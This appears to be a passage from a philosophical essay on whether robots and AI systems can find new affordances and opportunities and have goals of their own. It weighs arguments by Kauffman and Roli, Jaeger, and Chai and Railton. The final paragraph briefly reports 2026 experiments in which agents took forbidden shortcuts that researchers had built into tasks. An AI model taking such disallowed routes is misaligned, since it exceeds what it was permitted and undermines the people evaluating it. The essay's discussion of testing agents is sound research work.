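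A robot needs some knowledge of how objects behave to judge its progress. If it can predict the results of its moves, it may be able to make that judgement, and it can also reject many sequences of moves without trying them. *World Models and Predictive Coding for Cognitive and Developmental Robotics* (2023) treats a comprehensive model of affordances as a world model, which lets a robot predict how its surroundings will change if it acts. It also describes finding useful categories in raw sensor data as difficult. Chai and Railton report that robots still have significant trouble with perception and movement. These practical difficulties are serious, but they do not prove that a robot could never find the solution.

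In *What is consciousness?*, Kauffman and Roli (2021) make the weaker claim that a robot can "rarely" find such a series of new affordances in the time it has. If a robot can do so even rarely, then an algorithm can in principle find a new opportunity.

The swim bladder example makes the same difficulty worse. The organ evolved because fish varied and those with more useful organs left more offspring, not because any lungfish worked out that a wet lung would help it control its depth. This was also a blind search, and a very long one. If that search counts as finding an opportunity, then a robot that stumbles on the engine block's sharp corner has found one too.

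Roli and colleagues also appeal to simulations of evolution. In Avida, for example, digital "organisms" compete for resources and evolve, and some become parasites. Roli and colleagues say that every such simulation has eventually stopped producing greater complexity, and that the organisms exploit only what the programmers made exploitable. The first point is evidence about the simulations built so far. The second is hard to test, because whatever the organisms do, a critic can say afterwards that the rules allowed it.

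### Would the argument rule out brains?

If a brain follows ordinary physical laws, a large enough computer could presumably simulate one, and the simulated person might think of using the engine block. So either an algorithm can find new uses, or brains do something that no computer can simulate.

Kauffman and Roli choose the second answer. In *What is consciousness?*, they argue that brains must be partly quantum. In classical physics, a statement is either true or false, whereas it can be possible both that a coconut will break and that it won't. They infer that no classical system can model possible uses. But weather forecasters use classical computers to represent both rain and dry weather as possible, by giving each a probability. Kauffman and Roli describe their claim as new and admit that it "must survive severe critique".

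Kauffman and Roli's evidence that minds are quantum includes reports of telepathy and precognition, though most scientists do not accept that either occurs. They also cite data that supposedly show random number generators around the world behaving less randomly during major public events, such as the death of Nelson Mandela. Even if brains are quantum, that might not be enough for the argument, since an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer, although usually very slowly. Kauffman and Roli also discuss "trans-Turing" systems, which would go beyond familiar quantum computers, but nobody has shown that a brain is one.

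Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, gives a better answer. He accepts that computers can approximate physical processes but denies that a simulation is the same thing as the process, since a simulated storm does not make anyone wet. This argument is reasonable for life or consciousness. It is less convincing for discovering uses, because a good method of opening coconuts is just as good if it comes from a simulation.

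Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that machines cannot match human intelligence because nobody can perfectly model the human brain and nervous system. Rapaport (2023) makes a related objection in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replying that they have shown only that this is impossible in practice with current mathematics, not logically impossible.

### Goals of one's own

Even if the robot discovers that the block will crack the coconut, Jaeger would deny that the discovery is an opportunity for the robot. This argument does not depend on whether anyone can list the uses of an engine block.

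Jaeger starts from the fact that living things make and maintain themselves. A cell's metabolism produces the proteins and fats that form its enzymes and membrane, and these keep the metabolism going. The cell therefore has a goal that nobody gave it, which is to stay alive. A program's target always comes from outside, even when it is as general as completing phrases in a language, and the program does no work to stay in existence. People can store it, erase it and load it again, and it will run as well as before.

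Jaeger concedes that software can imitate self-maintenance. Researchers have built simulated grids whose patterns copy themselves, and programs that rewrite their own rules. But this software does not build the computer it runs on, whereas a cell makes its own parts. Jaeger considers it extremely unlikely that current methods will produce a real agent, and expects that general intelligence, if anyone creates it, will come from a biological laboratory.

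In *Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024), Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues connect the ability to notice what matters with having goals. A feature of a situation is relevant to an organism if it helps or hinders the organism's goals. They argue that nothing can be relevant to a program that has no goals. Jaeger also describes a regress. Before a program can search for a solution, somebody has to decide which features of the world to include, but that decision seems to require another search.

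Jaeger's own example of a bacterium suggests how the regress can end. Bacteria evolved mechanisms that distinguish food from poison because those with worse mechanisms tended to die, so they did not first have to work out which chemicals were worth distinguishing. Training could similarly leave a program with ways of selecting information that usually work, even if nobody can prove that they always will.

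One also does not have to share a goal to notice what serves it. An estate agent can see that a house is perfect for a client even if she would hate to live there, because she only has to know the client's goals.

### Does it matter where a goal comes from?

Suppose a robot must deliver a parcel to a customer by noon, and somebody leaves a gate open on a shorter route. If this raises the probability of on-time delivery from 0.6 to 0.9, the open gate's value relative to that goal is +0.3. An event's value relative to a goal does not depend on who chose the goal, so the figure is the same whether the customer, the manufacturer or the robot set the deadline.

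Chai and Railton say that people, too, acquire most of their goals from others, through social learning. If a manager asks a trainee to find a cheaper supplier and the trainee finds one, she has found an opportunity even though the goal was not her idea. Jaeger could reply that the trainee can reject the goal and the program can't. This is an important difference in independence, but the cheaper supplier is an opportunity whether or not the finder could have rejected the goal.

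Jaeger's argument is stronger as an account of who benefits. The open gate is good for the delivery and the customer, but perhaps not for the robot. If the robot values nothing, the opportunity is the customer's, and the robot has only recognised it on the customer's behalf. Most people who want a machine's help would be satisfied with that.

Self-maintenance also seems too narrow a basis for goals. A firm has no metabolism, but a fall in interest rates can be an opportunity for it. Jaeger could say that the firm's goals belong to the living people who run it. But people want to do things that don't help them survive, such as donating a kidney to a stranger. Jaeger explains most self-sacrifice by its benefits to relatives or other members of the species. This may explain why such desires evolved, but the donor's goal is to help the stranger, not to stay alive.

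Chai and Railton treat agency as a matter of degree. They list seven capacities:

- representing the environment and one's own state
- having or acquiring goals
- assigning expected values to possible actions
- choosing between actions
- planning and monitoring one's progress
- learning from results
- doing all this without outside control

A sponge larva can swim towards the light, avoid immediate threats and find a place to settle on a reef, though it cannot plan. A robotic vacuum cleaner can learn a map of a room by wandering around and start itself when the floor gets dusty. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that either is an agent, as long as we remember how limited both are. Jaeger considers the larva an agent but the vacuum cleaner a tool.

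Their list helps separate recognising an opportunity from benefiting from one. If somebody opens the door to a dusty hall and the vacuum cleaner assigns a higher expected value to going there, it has recognised an opportunity relative to the goal of removing dust. But none of the seven capacities determines whether a clean hall is good for the vacuum cleaner.

### Finding new means to a given goal

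Chai and Railton report that people still set most of the goals of AI systems, and the systems choose only the steps towards them. If a user asks for a cinema ticket, an AI agent might check the showing times, read reviews and consider the user's tastes without being told to. They say such systems show some ability to generalise to new applications, but leave open how far this will lead to genuine reasoning about hypothetical situations. They do not think an agent's goals must always come from outside, since people and other animals revise even their final goals.

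Mathematics is a harder test of whether machines can find new means, because a proof can require an idea that nobody has had before. Roli and colleagues describe mathematical discovery as a series of insights that no algorithm could have. They quote Wiles, who compared his work to stumbling through dark rooms until he found each light switch. But they also say that every proof is a deduction, which they think algorithms can perform. If a machine finds a proof that mathematicians had failed to find, it has found an unlisted means to a given goal, whether or not it had anything like Wiles's experience. The proof would not show that the machine wanted the theorem to be true, or that it would have chosen the problem for itself.

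Tests of unusual tool use are easy to misread. Several papers describe cracking coconuts on an engine block, so a language model that suggests it may only be repeating what it has read. In their 2026 experiments, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues built the forbidden shortcuts into the tasks, so an agent that took one had found something they had already foreseen. A better test would give a machine a goal and a set of objects with no published solution, then check whether its method worked on the real objects. A machine that passed could find new means, but the researchers would still have given it the goal.
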